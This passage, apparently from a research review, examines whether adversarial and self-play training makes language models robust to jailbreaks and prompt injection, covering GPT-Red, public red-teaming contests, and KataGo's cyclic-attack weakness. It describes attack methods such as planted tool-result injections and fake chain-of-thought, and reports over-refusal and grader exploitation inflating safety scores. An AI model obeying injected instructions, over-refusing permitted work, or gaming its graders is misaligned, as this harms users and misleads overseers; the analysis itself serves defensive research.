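The score is the share of possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model is safe 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 75% of the remaining gap. The best methods closed 67% for jailbreaks and 79% for prompt injection, averaged over the tests the agents could optimise. They also beat the untrained models on both held-out tests, and the improvement persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models 1.8 and 2 times as large. (The 4.7-fold increase in the abstract comes from another problem, power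 seeking.)

A follow-up experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some of the clearest evidence that variety matters. They ran a team that could see its score on only one prompt-injection test. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). For jailbreaks, they ran three teams with one test each. All three improved on their own test, but the average change on tests they hadn't seen was within three percentage points of zero. Similarly, when Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas resembling an existing safety test, measured misbehaviour fell but results on held-out audits did not improve.

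In these experiments, the variety was in the tests that guided the search, not in the training prompts. For seven of the ten problems in the study, the size of the training set had almost no correlation with a method's score. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users against the evidence, agents limited to ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap. Allowing one more training objective, a KL term that taught the model to imitate its own better answers, raised this to 18.7%. That result covers one model and only the tests the agents were optimising, but it suggests that not every difference between methods comes from their data.

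Over-refusal was again the easiest way to raise a safety score. For the team that optimised HarmBench alone, methods that failed an over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. The main runs also made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. IFEval scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points for both jailbreaks and prompt injection, a drop too small to fail the study's capability check.

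Giving every method the same compute budget makes them comparable with one another, but 30 minutes on one GPU nearly rules out a game. Reinforcement learning was rare because it needs more time than that, and a Self-RedTeam run takes 8 to 16 GPU-hours, at least 16 times the budget. The study shows that short training with no opponent can carry over to some new attacks and settings, but it can't show whether a game with the same budget would carry over to more of them.

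### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train three groups of defenders from the same starting model, with the same judge and reward. The first group would train against an attacker that learns, the second against a frozen attacker, and the third on a large, varied set of fixed prompts. Comparing the first two groups would measure what the attacker's learning adds, and comparing the last two would show whether generating new prompts during training is better than collecting a good set beforehand.

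Comparisons with static training have to count the computing used by the attacker. Without auxiliary fine-tuning, Self-RedTeam took 44% to 48% longer than static training and processed 50% more samples. The extra samples were the attacker's own turns, so the defender got no additional practice. A fair comparison would let the developers of the static set use the same amount of computing to find more or harder prompts, as Hu and colleagues did.

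In a fourth group, developers could train a new defender on every prompt from one self-play run, in the original order. The attacker would have chosen those prompts to exploit the weaknesses of the original defender, not the new one. If the new defender did equally well on new attacks, the game would be valuable only as a way of producing data.

All the groups would need to be tested on the same withheld attack methods, including whole families of attacks that are absent from the seeds, the attacker's warm-up data and the fixed set. Some of the attacks should adapt to each defender after its training is finished. The tests should also compare defenders at similar rates of compliance with benign prompts, since otherwise the group that refuses most could appear the most robust.

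The number of training runs may limit these comparisons more than the number of prompts does. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% attack success rate from a 15% rate requires about 700 independent prompts per defender. But Self-RedTeam's results on WildJailbreak varied by about 8 points between checkpoints of the Llama without refusals. If that is the standard deviation between runs, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 40 runs per group, though a more stable method would need far fewer.

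None of the comparisons above meets these conditions. Among those on small open models, the frozen-attacker tests in AdvGame and MAGIC come closest. OpenAI has made a similar comparison at a much larger scale.

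## OpenAI's large-scale self-play and tests of released models

OpenAI used self-play to train GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call this the largest safety training run ever documented. The run used about as much computing as reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use but used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, released publicly in July 2026 as three models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

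GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, so the defender must ignore the planted instructions and carry on with its work. By contrast, the experiments on small open models mostly concerned harmful requests in chat.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

A round of training goes like this:

1. The training system picks an ordinary task for an agent, such as a web search or a coding job, and one of several defender models to do it.
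2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, usually a single tool result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the agent leak simulated private data.
3. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
4. Programs and judge models check that the attack keeps to the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender resumes its task with the injection in place.
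6. The attacker earns a reward if the injection achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.
7. Both models learn from the result.

The checks in step 4 stop the attacker from winning by changing something that a real outsider could not reach, such as the user's own settings. They also limit the game to attacks that edit one tool response or a set of unprivileged files, so an equilibrium would not cover an attack that combines several tool responses.

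With every reward simplified to 0 or 1, the payoffs for an indirect injection are:

| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the injection and finishes the task | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores the injection but abandons the task | 0 | 0 |
| Carries out the injected instruction | 1 | 0 |

The second row means the game is not zero-sum. A defender gains nothing by stopping work whenever a document looks suspicious, nor does an attacker benefit from merely confusing the defender. Paulus and colleagues changed the attacker's reward in AdvGame to avoid rewarding attacks that only confuse the defender.

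The argument behind the Self-RedTeam theorem still holds with these payoffs if the defender can tell injections from legitimate content. There would then be no successful injections at an exact Nash equilibrium, but the defender could still abandon its task when it meets an injection the attacker never sends.

Wallace and colleagues used different rewards for direct injections and jailbreaks. In direct injection, a program checks whether the defender broke a rule set by a higher-priority message, and the attacker's and defender's rewards are often exact opposites. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one, and the attacker tries to raise this score while the defender tries to lower it. The attacker won some direct-injection games by exploiting ambiguities in a rule or in the program that graded it, which had little to do with safety. An August addition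 to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes improved grading that removes some of this ambiguity.

### Learning attackers compared with frozen ones

The ablations in AdvGame and MAGIC left doubt about whether an attacker that learns improves much on one that only rewrites prompts. Wallace and colleagues made the same comparison with a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender. They used tasks from IH-Challenge, a collection in which the defender must follow rules such as never revealing a PIN.

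OpenAI trained a separate defender against each of three attackers. The first attacker was a frozen model prompted to write attacks, the second was a frozen model that could also test its drafts on the defender, and the third learned through self-play. The defender trained against the third attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to held-out direct injections.

This is the clearest evidence so far that letting the attacker learn can help, possibly because a frozen attacker never reaches some kinds of attack. In the self-play runs, simple attempts to override the system prompt appeared early, while stronger and more complex kinds of attack, such as "fake chain-of-thought", appeared only later in training.

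The held-out tests probably favoured self-play, however. Five of the six direct-injection benchmarks the paper describes consist of attacks from OpenAI's own automated attackers, and four of those five come entirely from trained attackers. Only TensorTrust comes from an outside source, an online game between people. A defender that practised against a learning attacker had therefore probably met attacks more like those in the tests. Results on TensorTrust alone would better measure robustness to unfamiliar attacks than the average that Wallace and colleagues use for this comparison.

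The same runs give some evidence against cycling. The attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to stop a method, then recovered as the attacker found another. Wallace and colleagues also tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every defender, including those from early in training. If the attacker had been cycling through the same methods, it should have lost some of its ability to beat older defenders.

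### Why GPT-Red faced many defenders

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against a defender that did not learn also overspecialized. They became better at beating that defender but did worse against models they had not trained against. Similarly, in the population experiment by Ma and colleagues, a defender trained against one fixed attacker was unsafe against others.

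OpenAI responded by training the attacker against many defenders with different strengths. No single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for its weakness. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, Wallace and colleagues took the attacks that had worked on one and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, which shows that the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent. Because none of the nine defenders was being trained, the experiment does not show whether training on this wider range of attacks makes a defender more robust.

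For the full run, GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against earlier models and GPT-5.5 itself. It then did well in settings it had not trained on. After practising on a simulation, it attacked a vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50. On ten new data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 without this training made similar progress on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones.

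These results are about how well the attacker, GPT-Red, generalises. That ability makes it a more demanding opponent, but a model trained on its attacks could still learn to resist only those attacks.

### The public competition behind several tests

Several tests of GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 reuse scenarios from a public contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

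Contestants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents using ordinary software tools (4.8%), followed by agents operating a graphical interface (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

Attacks succeeded at much higher rates per scenario than per attempt. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), the lowest share for any model. For every model, successes rose roughly linearly with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of working attacks.

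Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A model's resistance to attacks written for a weaker model is therefore poor evidence that it is robust. Attacks that succeed against a strong model are useful for testing others.

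Attackers in the contest also had advantages they would often lack in practice. They could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but they had only one message to cause it. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to a single injection. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning.

OpenAI later had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of these scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The 13% figure is hard to reconcile with the contest, where attackers broke at least 35% of scenarios for every model. It may be an average over individual human attacks, or it may cover a different set of scenarios. If it is an average, comparing it with a search that can keep trying until something works exaggerates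 GPT-Red's advantage. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it could not test its drafts on the defender and much better when it could, so access to the defender also accounts for part of the difference.

### GPT-5.6 on attacks withheld from training

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of material that it had not trained on:

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks |
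|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacks | The more successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks | GPT-Red |
| Withheld datasets | One dataset of tasks from each domain, such as web search | OpenAI's automated attacks |
| Agentic coding | The entire domain | OpenAI's automated attacks |
| Repeat of the competition | The scenarios | GPT-Red, adapting to each model |
| Attacks from the competition | The scenarios and the attackers | People |

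In the first three tests, GPT-5.6 learned to resist more than half of the attacks, and 89% in the best case. These attacks were designed to be difficult, so the results are good evidence that the training carried over to some new tasks. Agentic coding is the most informative test because it involves a new setting, not just new examples. Even in the best case, about one attack in nine succeeded, apart from any that the graders misjudged. Wallace and colleagues point out that errors in labels and rewards sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

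The strong half of the attacks was both less familiar to GPT-5.6 and harder to resist than the weak half, so these results do not cleanly measure a generalisation gap. GPT-5.6 would probably have done worse on the strong half even if it had trained on both.

In the repeat of the competition, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. TechRepublic reports rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The smaller models did slightly better than the flagship, so the robustness does not seem to depend on using the most capable model.

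OpenAI divides successful attacks by queries to the defender, so a rate below 4% is less safe than it sounds. An attacker that broke every scenario on its 25th query and then moved on would score exactly 4%. The rate therefore can't be compared with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is calculated per scenario. It can be used to compare models tested in the same way, and by that measure each new OpenAI model was more robust than the last.

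None of the human attacks from the competition worked when Wallace and colleagues replayed them against GPT-5.6. (The grader recorded one success, but a person checked it and found it was a mistake.) People had written those attacks for older models, and the competition's own replays showed that attacks on weak models transfer badly to strong ones. On similar scenarios, an attacker that could adapt succeeded on nearly 4% of its queries. Adaptive attackers have repeatedly defeated defences that looked strong on fixed tests.

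The largest improvement was on fake chain-of-thought attacks, of which GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. This is better evidence that training fixed a known weakness than that robustness generalised to unfamiliar attacks. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this type of attack, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which probably included many of this type, if not these particular ones.

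### How much of the improvement came from self-play

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate prompts for GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 took no part in the self-play. For GPT-5.6, this setup resembles the frozen-attacker versions of AdvGame and MAGIC, but with a much stronger attacker. Self-play may have been essential for producing that attacker, but GPT-5.6 could be just a defender trained on an excellent set of hard examples.

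The equilibrium theorems have limited application here because OpenAI did not measure how close any pair of models came to equilibrium. GPT-Red had trained only against earlier models, so an attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 might succeed much more often.

Earlier releases suggest that it would. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors for several releases, yet GPT-Red reliably broke all of them up to GPT-5.5. Training on a weaker attacker's prompts did not protect those models against a stronger attacker of the same kind. Wallace and colleagues hope for a cycle of steady improvement in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker. If this works, the next attacker should be able to find weaknesses in GPT-5.6.

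The comparison with GPT-5.1 also mixes GPT-Red's contribution with everything else that changed over several releases. Two older tests with fixed injections show how gradual the improvement was. The table, which uses figures from OpenAI's system card, gives the share of attacks each model resisted:

| Fixed test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services, such as email | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
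| Search and function calling | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

Most of the gain on connected services had arrived by GPT-5.2. The paper dates the first use of GPT-Red's predecessors in training to GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's post dates it to GPT-5.3. If the post is right, other changes produced that 32-point gain. Google's models also improved between generations. In Dziemian and colleagues' replays, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. The published comparisons don't include a version of GPT-5.6 trained in the same way but without GPT-Red's attacks, which OpenAI would need to isolate GPT-Red's effect.

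Over-refusal seems a less likely explanation here than in the small experiments. OpenAI reports that ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that it used dedicated tasks to test for needless refusals.

The biggest problem is that GPT-Red supplied both the training prompts and most of the tests. Its attacks on new tasks may still be close to the training prompts, in the sense used in the earlier distance bound, so success against them does little to bound GPT-5.6's performance against attackers that use different strategies. A better test would use attackers that OpenAI did not train and that adapt to the finished model.

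### Better at injections, no better at jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are a rough test of whether robustness to one family of attacks transfers to another, because GPT-Red trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection. It also trained less on multi-turn conversations and images. If GPT-5.6 learned something general about manipulation from resisting injections, it should also have become harder to jailbreak.

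Sol apparently did not improve against jailbreaks as it did against injections. OpenAI tested it without its production safeguards, against attackers that adapt over several turns, and it performed about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers updated versions released in August, likewise reports that the new models are comparable with their predecessors. OpenAI calls the jailbreak test provisional and expects its results to vary most when attackers get many attempts, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed, but one as large as the improvement against injections would have been hard to miss.

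Refusals of plainly dangerous requests did not improve consistently either. Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. Its compliance with harmless biology requests rose from 91.7% to 98.9%.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds while OpenAI fixed the problems the institute found. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are attacks that work on many forbidden requests without changes for each one. It often needed only hours to find them, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block the specific attacks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

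The institute had more help than an ordinary attacker would. As it worked, it could read the exact policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the safety classifiers' labels. Four private firms had similar access for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. These tests covered the whole system, so an attacker had to get past both the model's safety training and the filters outside the model. The institute's success is therefore stronger evidence of weakness than success against the model alone would have been.

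OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks shows how much of the protection can come from those filters. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the filters on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after further repairs it solved none. Users of the released product benefit from this drop, but it is not evidence that the model's own safety policy generalised.

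### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026, and OpenAI continued to train against automated attackers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% of direct injections.

Gray Swan provided an outside comparison using 1,810 attacks from its public contests in early 2026. Averaged over scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

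Both tests show a large improvement, but the improvement is much larger against GPT-Red. Failures there fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. If we assume that attempts are independent, Gray Swan's figures correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a factor of 3.5:

| Attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol, per attempt | GPT-6 Astra, per attempt | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18 times |
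| Gray Swan's contests | about 2.1% | about 0.6% | 3.5 times |

The conversion is rough because repeated attempts are seldom independent. The two tests also measure different things, since GPT-Red adapts to its target and Gray Swan's attacks are fixed. Still, we would expect a gap of this size if part of the training taught Astra to resist GPT-Red in particular. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards enabled, so some of the 3.5-fold improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model.

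Astra is also harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6. It refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, and OpenAI credits new techniques for training robustness. The system card describes a better test design than the one for GPT-5.6. Half of the fixed jailbreaks came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of training, and OpenAI describes the attackers in the multi-turn test as "quite different from the attackers used for training". Astra improved on both tests, which is encouraging evidence that robustness transfers between attackers within the family of jailbreaks.

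The fixed jailbreaks exaggerate the difference between the two models, because OpenAI's attackers had written them to beat earlier models. The system card also does not show that the new techniques involved a game. In both releases, robustness rose most clearly against the attacks OpenAI had targeted in training, which were injections for GPT-5.6 and both injections and jailbreaks for Astra.

In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, offering $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections and adding new scenarios each week until 2 November. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in 2024 skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day, and that companies have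 made their models substantially more robust since then. He also said that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are now able and willing to do it. A falling success rate in public contests could therefore partly reflect a shortage of skilled attackers.

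## Evidence from Go and image classification

Measuring exploitability requires freezing a finished defender and training a new attacker against it. Few of the language model experiments included this test, but researchers have run it repeatedly on programs that play the board game Go. Go also avoids several complications of language model safety because it is a two-player zero-sum game, its rules settle every result exactly, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Research on image classifiers examines how far resistance to one type of attack carries over to other types.

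### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human, learned through self-play, with one network playing both sides. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program uses both to search ahead before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained networks whose only purpose was to beat KataGo:

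1. A new network with random weights played against an early, weak version of KataGo that had stopped learning.
2. Once it won often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to versions that searched more.
3. It learned only from its own moves, and it could consult KataGo's network to predict replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. But another adversary, trained against the protected version, found a different weakness. In this cyclic attack, the adversary captures large groups of KataGo's stones that form a ring, which KataGo misjudges.

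The cyclic adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo by the original estimate, and 10% by a later one.

If the players take each colour equally often, each should win half the games at equilibrium. An adversary wins 97% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

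The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs whom KataGo would beat. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had started calling programs like KataGo "typically superhuman".

A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to use the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits Shin's win to securing territory and avoiding fights, which is ordinary good play. KataGo's strength against opponents who play well was almost no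 help in predicting how it would do against somebody who knew its weakness.

### Why self-play missed the weakness

Two of the explanations for language models' vulnerabilities cannot explain KataGo's. The referee in Go makes no mistakes, so KataGo could not have learned to exploit a faulty judge. Every move the adversary made was also legal during self-play, so no restriction on the attacker kept its strategy out of training. The strategy still never emerged in more than 15,000 GPU-days of self-play.

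In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. A self-play opponent uses the same network, so it would probably misjudge the ring too and therefore not attack it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that playing only an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the program stuck in a local equilibrium. The same problem could affect Self-RedTeam, in which one network both attacks and defends.

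Self-play does not always leave a player this easy to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play. Opponents trained to exploit an early version earned about 1.0 unit per round, but only about 0.25 against later versions. These figures are lower bounds, since a better exploiter might have earned more.

Training against a population of opponents is a commonly suggested improvement on self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that in the fighting game Street Fighter, two population methods produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. But a newly trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every player in the comparison.

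### Three defences and new adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used even a little search. After the adversary was trained further, however, it won 47% of games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits.

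Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how adversaries trained against each defender performed. The computing figures include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

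| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
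| Nine rounds, final adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All of the defences failed. All but one of the attacks in the table were variations on the cyclic attack. The exception, which won 91% of games, led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and a newer cyclic one to its training in February 2024, but the May 2024 version still lost most of its games to another cyclic adversary.

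The 467% figure overstates how much more compute was needed to attack the vision transformer. The defender had trained for only 563 GPU-days, and the figure includes the 2,223 GPU-days spent training the original cyclic adversary, which was the starting point for the attack. Adapting that adversary took about 409 more GPU-days, less than the defender's own training. Even without adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at 512 visits, so two quite different networks had learned a similar weakness.

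The nine-round defence most resembles the games developers use for language models. In each round, the defender learned to beat the latest adversary at least 95% of the time and usually kept beating the earlier ones. The adversaries also kept beating earlier defenders. This is steady progress, unlike the endless cycling in the proof by Balcan and colleagues. OpenAI saw a similar pattern when it tested GPT-Red's attackers against defenders from different stages of training. In Go, however, the final defender was still not close to an equilibrium. An adversary that had never played the first eight defenders beat it in 81% of games.

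The repeated rounds did provide some protection. That adversary's win rate fell to 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits per move, while the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended KataGo at the same setting. Only the adversary trained through all nine rounds did well against deeper search. The defence also weakened ordinary play somewhat, as the undefended KataGo won 66% of its games against the nine-round defender when both used 4,096 visits.

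To a human player, the cyclic attacks differ only in minor ways, such as the shape of the stones inside the ring, and amateurs can defend against all of them. The Go programs learned to defend against each version without learning the general idea. The equivalent for a language model would be learning to resist several kinds of role play and then failing on a slightly different one.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any fixed attack took little computing, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make one robust. The bottleneck was training the adversaries, which took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. A language model's attacker may need a similarly large share of the computing. Self-RedTeam goes through its seed prompts only once, so it searches for weaknesses far less thoroughly than the Go adversaries did.

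### Newer networks

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success against the original adversary with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games played from positions where a ring had already formed, the adversary won 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's first defence had also done well until a new adversary was trained against it.

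Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. The convolutional network's 70% failure rate therefore suggests that self-play is not the only cause of the weakness. Human games probably contain few such rings, so neither self-play nor training on human games would give a network much practice with them.

The KataGo project moved to transformers in August 2026. According to its training site, the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The project rates its networks only in games against one another, which it warns may inflate the ratings slightly. Such games are unlikely to reveal a weakness that all the networks share, so the ratings are not evidence that the transformers resist cyclic attacks.

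### Robust overfitting in image classifiers

An attacker can make an image classifier fail by changing the image very slightly. In the standard defence, each training step searches for the most harmful change within a limit ε and teaches the classifier to withstand it, as latent adversarial training does with a language model's activations. This is a zero-sum game. Researchers usually measure the size of a change by its L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value, or its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

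Training an ordinary classifier for longer than necessary seldom does much harm. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that after a certain point the classifier keeps becoming more robust on its training images while becoming less robust on new ones. This effect, called robust overfitting, occurred on four standard image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and with both measures of how much an attack changes an image.

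These tests use the same attack as in training and change only the images, which is the mildest kind of unfamiliarity. If robustness can decline even then, a defender's rising success in its training game is not evidence that it is becoming safer outside that game.

The best remedy was early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model that does best on images outside the training set. It matched the gains from almost every improvement to adversarial training published by then, and no other remedy that Rice and colleagues tried did significantly better by itself. Much of the apparent progress had come from comparing new methods with a baseline that had trained for too long. Comparisons between self-play and static training could mislead for the same reason, unless researchers choose the best stopping point for each method.

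Robust overfitting may be less of a problem for self-play because Self-RedTeam's attacker keeps generating new text, whereas an image classifier trains on the same images many times. A defender trained repeatedly on a small, fixed set of jailbreaks has more opportunity to memorise them.

### Image attacks of a new type

A simple calculation shows why resistance to one type of change need not protect against another. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to between 0 and 1. Suppose one classifier was trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.03 and another against L2 changes of up to 0.5.

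| Change to the image | L∞ size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Every number changes by 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.66 |
| One number changes by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first change is within the L∞ limit but more than three times the L2 limit, and the second is within the L2 limit but about 17 times the L∞ limit. Each classifier could therefore be perfectly robust to the attacks in its own game without any guarantee of robustness to the attacks in the other. Bending an image or covering part of it can exceed both limits, even when a person can still easily recognise the subject.

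Experiments confirm that transfer is unreliable. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced four new attacks for a test on ImageNet and found that existing defences provided little robustness to attacks they had not trained on. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against one type of perturbation can even make a classifier worse at resisting another, as sometimes happened with elastic deformation, which bends the image. Safety tuning had a similar effect in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*.

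Transfer also depends on the data. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) found that on one simple image collection, adversarial training helped with every natural change tested, such as hiding part of the picture. On CIFAR-10 it helped only with hidden parts, and it did not help on collections that require fine distinctions, such as between car models. Training on natural changes transferred better to other natural changes.

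One way to improve transfer is to make the classifier's internal features less sensitive to changes in the image. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* adds a training penalty for features that vary a lot across the permitted changes. The penalty improved robustness to some unfamiliar attacks on three image datasets.

A simplified argument shows why this could work and what it assumes. Let s be the furthest that any training attack can move the features. Suppose that new attacks can move them at most k times as far, and that the loss rises by at most c for each unit of movement. A new attack can then raise the loss by at most

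c × k × s.

The penalty reduces s, which lowers this limit as long as k stays moderate. If a new attack affects features that the training attacks did not, k could be so large that the limit is useless. For a language model, k might stay moderate for longer versions of a familiar suffix, but we have little reason to expect this when the attack moves from chat to tools.

### How far the comparisons carry

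A language model's clearest advantage over a Go program is that it can refuse, which is safe whatever the prompt. Go has no move that is safe against everything the opponent might do next. The language model therefore does not have to outplay its attacker, as long as it recognises the harmful request.

But KataGo did not recognize the cyclic attack. A simple legal move would have saved its stones, and it did not choose that move because its network rated the position as won. A language model that mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one will fail to refuse for the same reason. Developers can make a model refuse whenever it is uncertain, but this leads to over-refusal, a problem with no equivalent in Go. Refusal is also less useful against prompt injection, because the model still has a task to finish.

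Search in Go is somewhat like private reasoning in a language model, since both use extra computation to check an initial judgement. More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. Longer reasoning may likewise reduce successful attacks without eliminating them, particularly if the model keeps relying on the same mistaken judgement.

The image results apply less directly to language models because prompts have no simple measure of distance. A developer can define every image within ε of a photograph and train against that set. Counting changed words is not an equivalent measure for prompts, since changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, while rewording the whole request can leave its purpose intact. Guarantees for small changes therefore provide little assurance against jailbreaks. The failures on new types of image attack are more relevant, because a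 new jailbreak method also falls outside the set the developer planned for.

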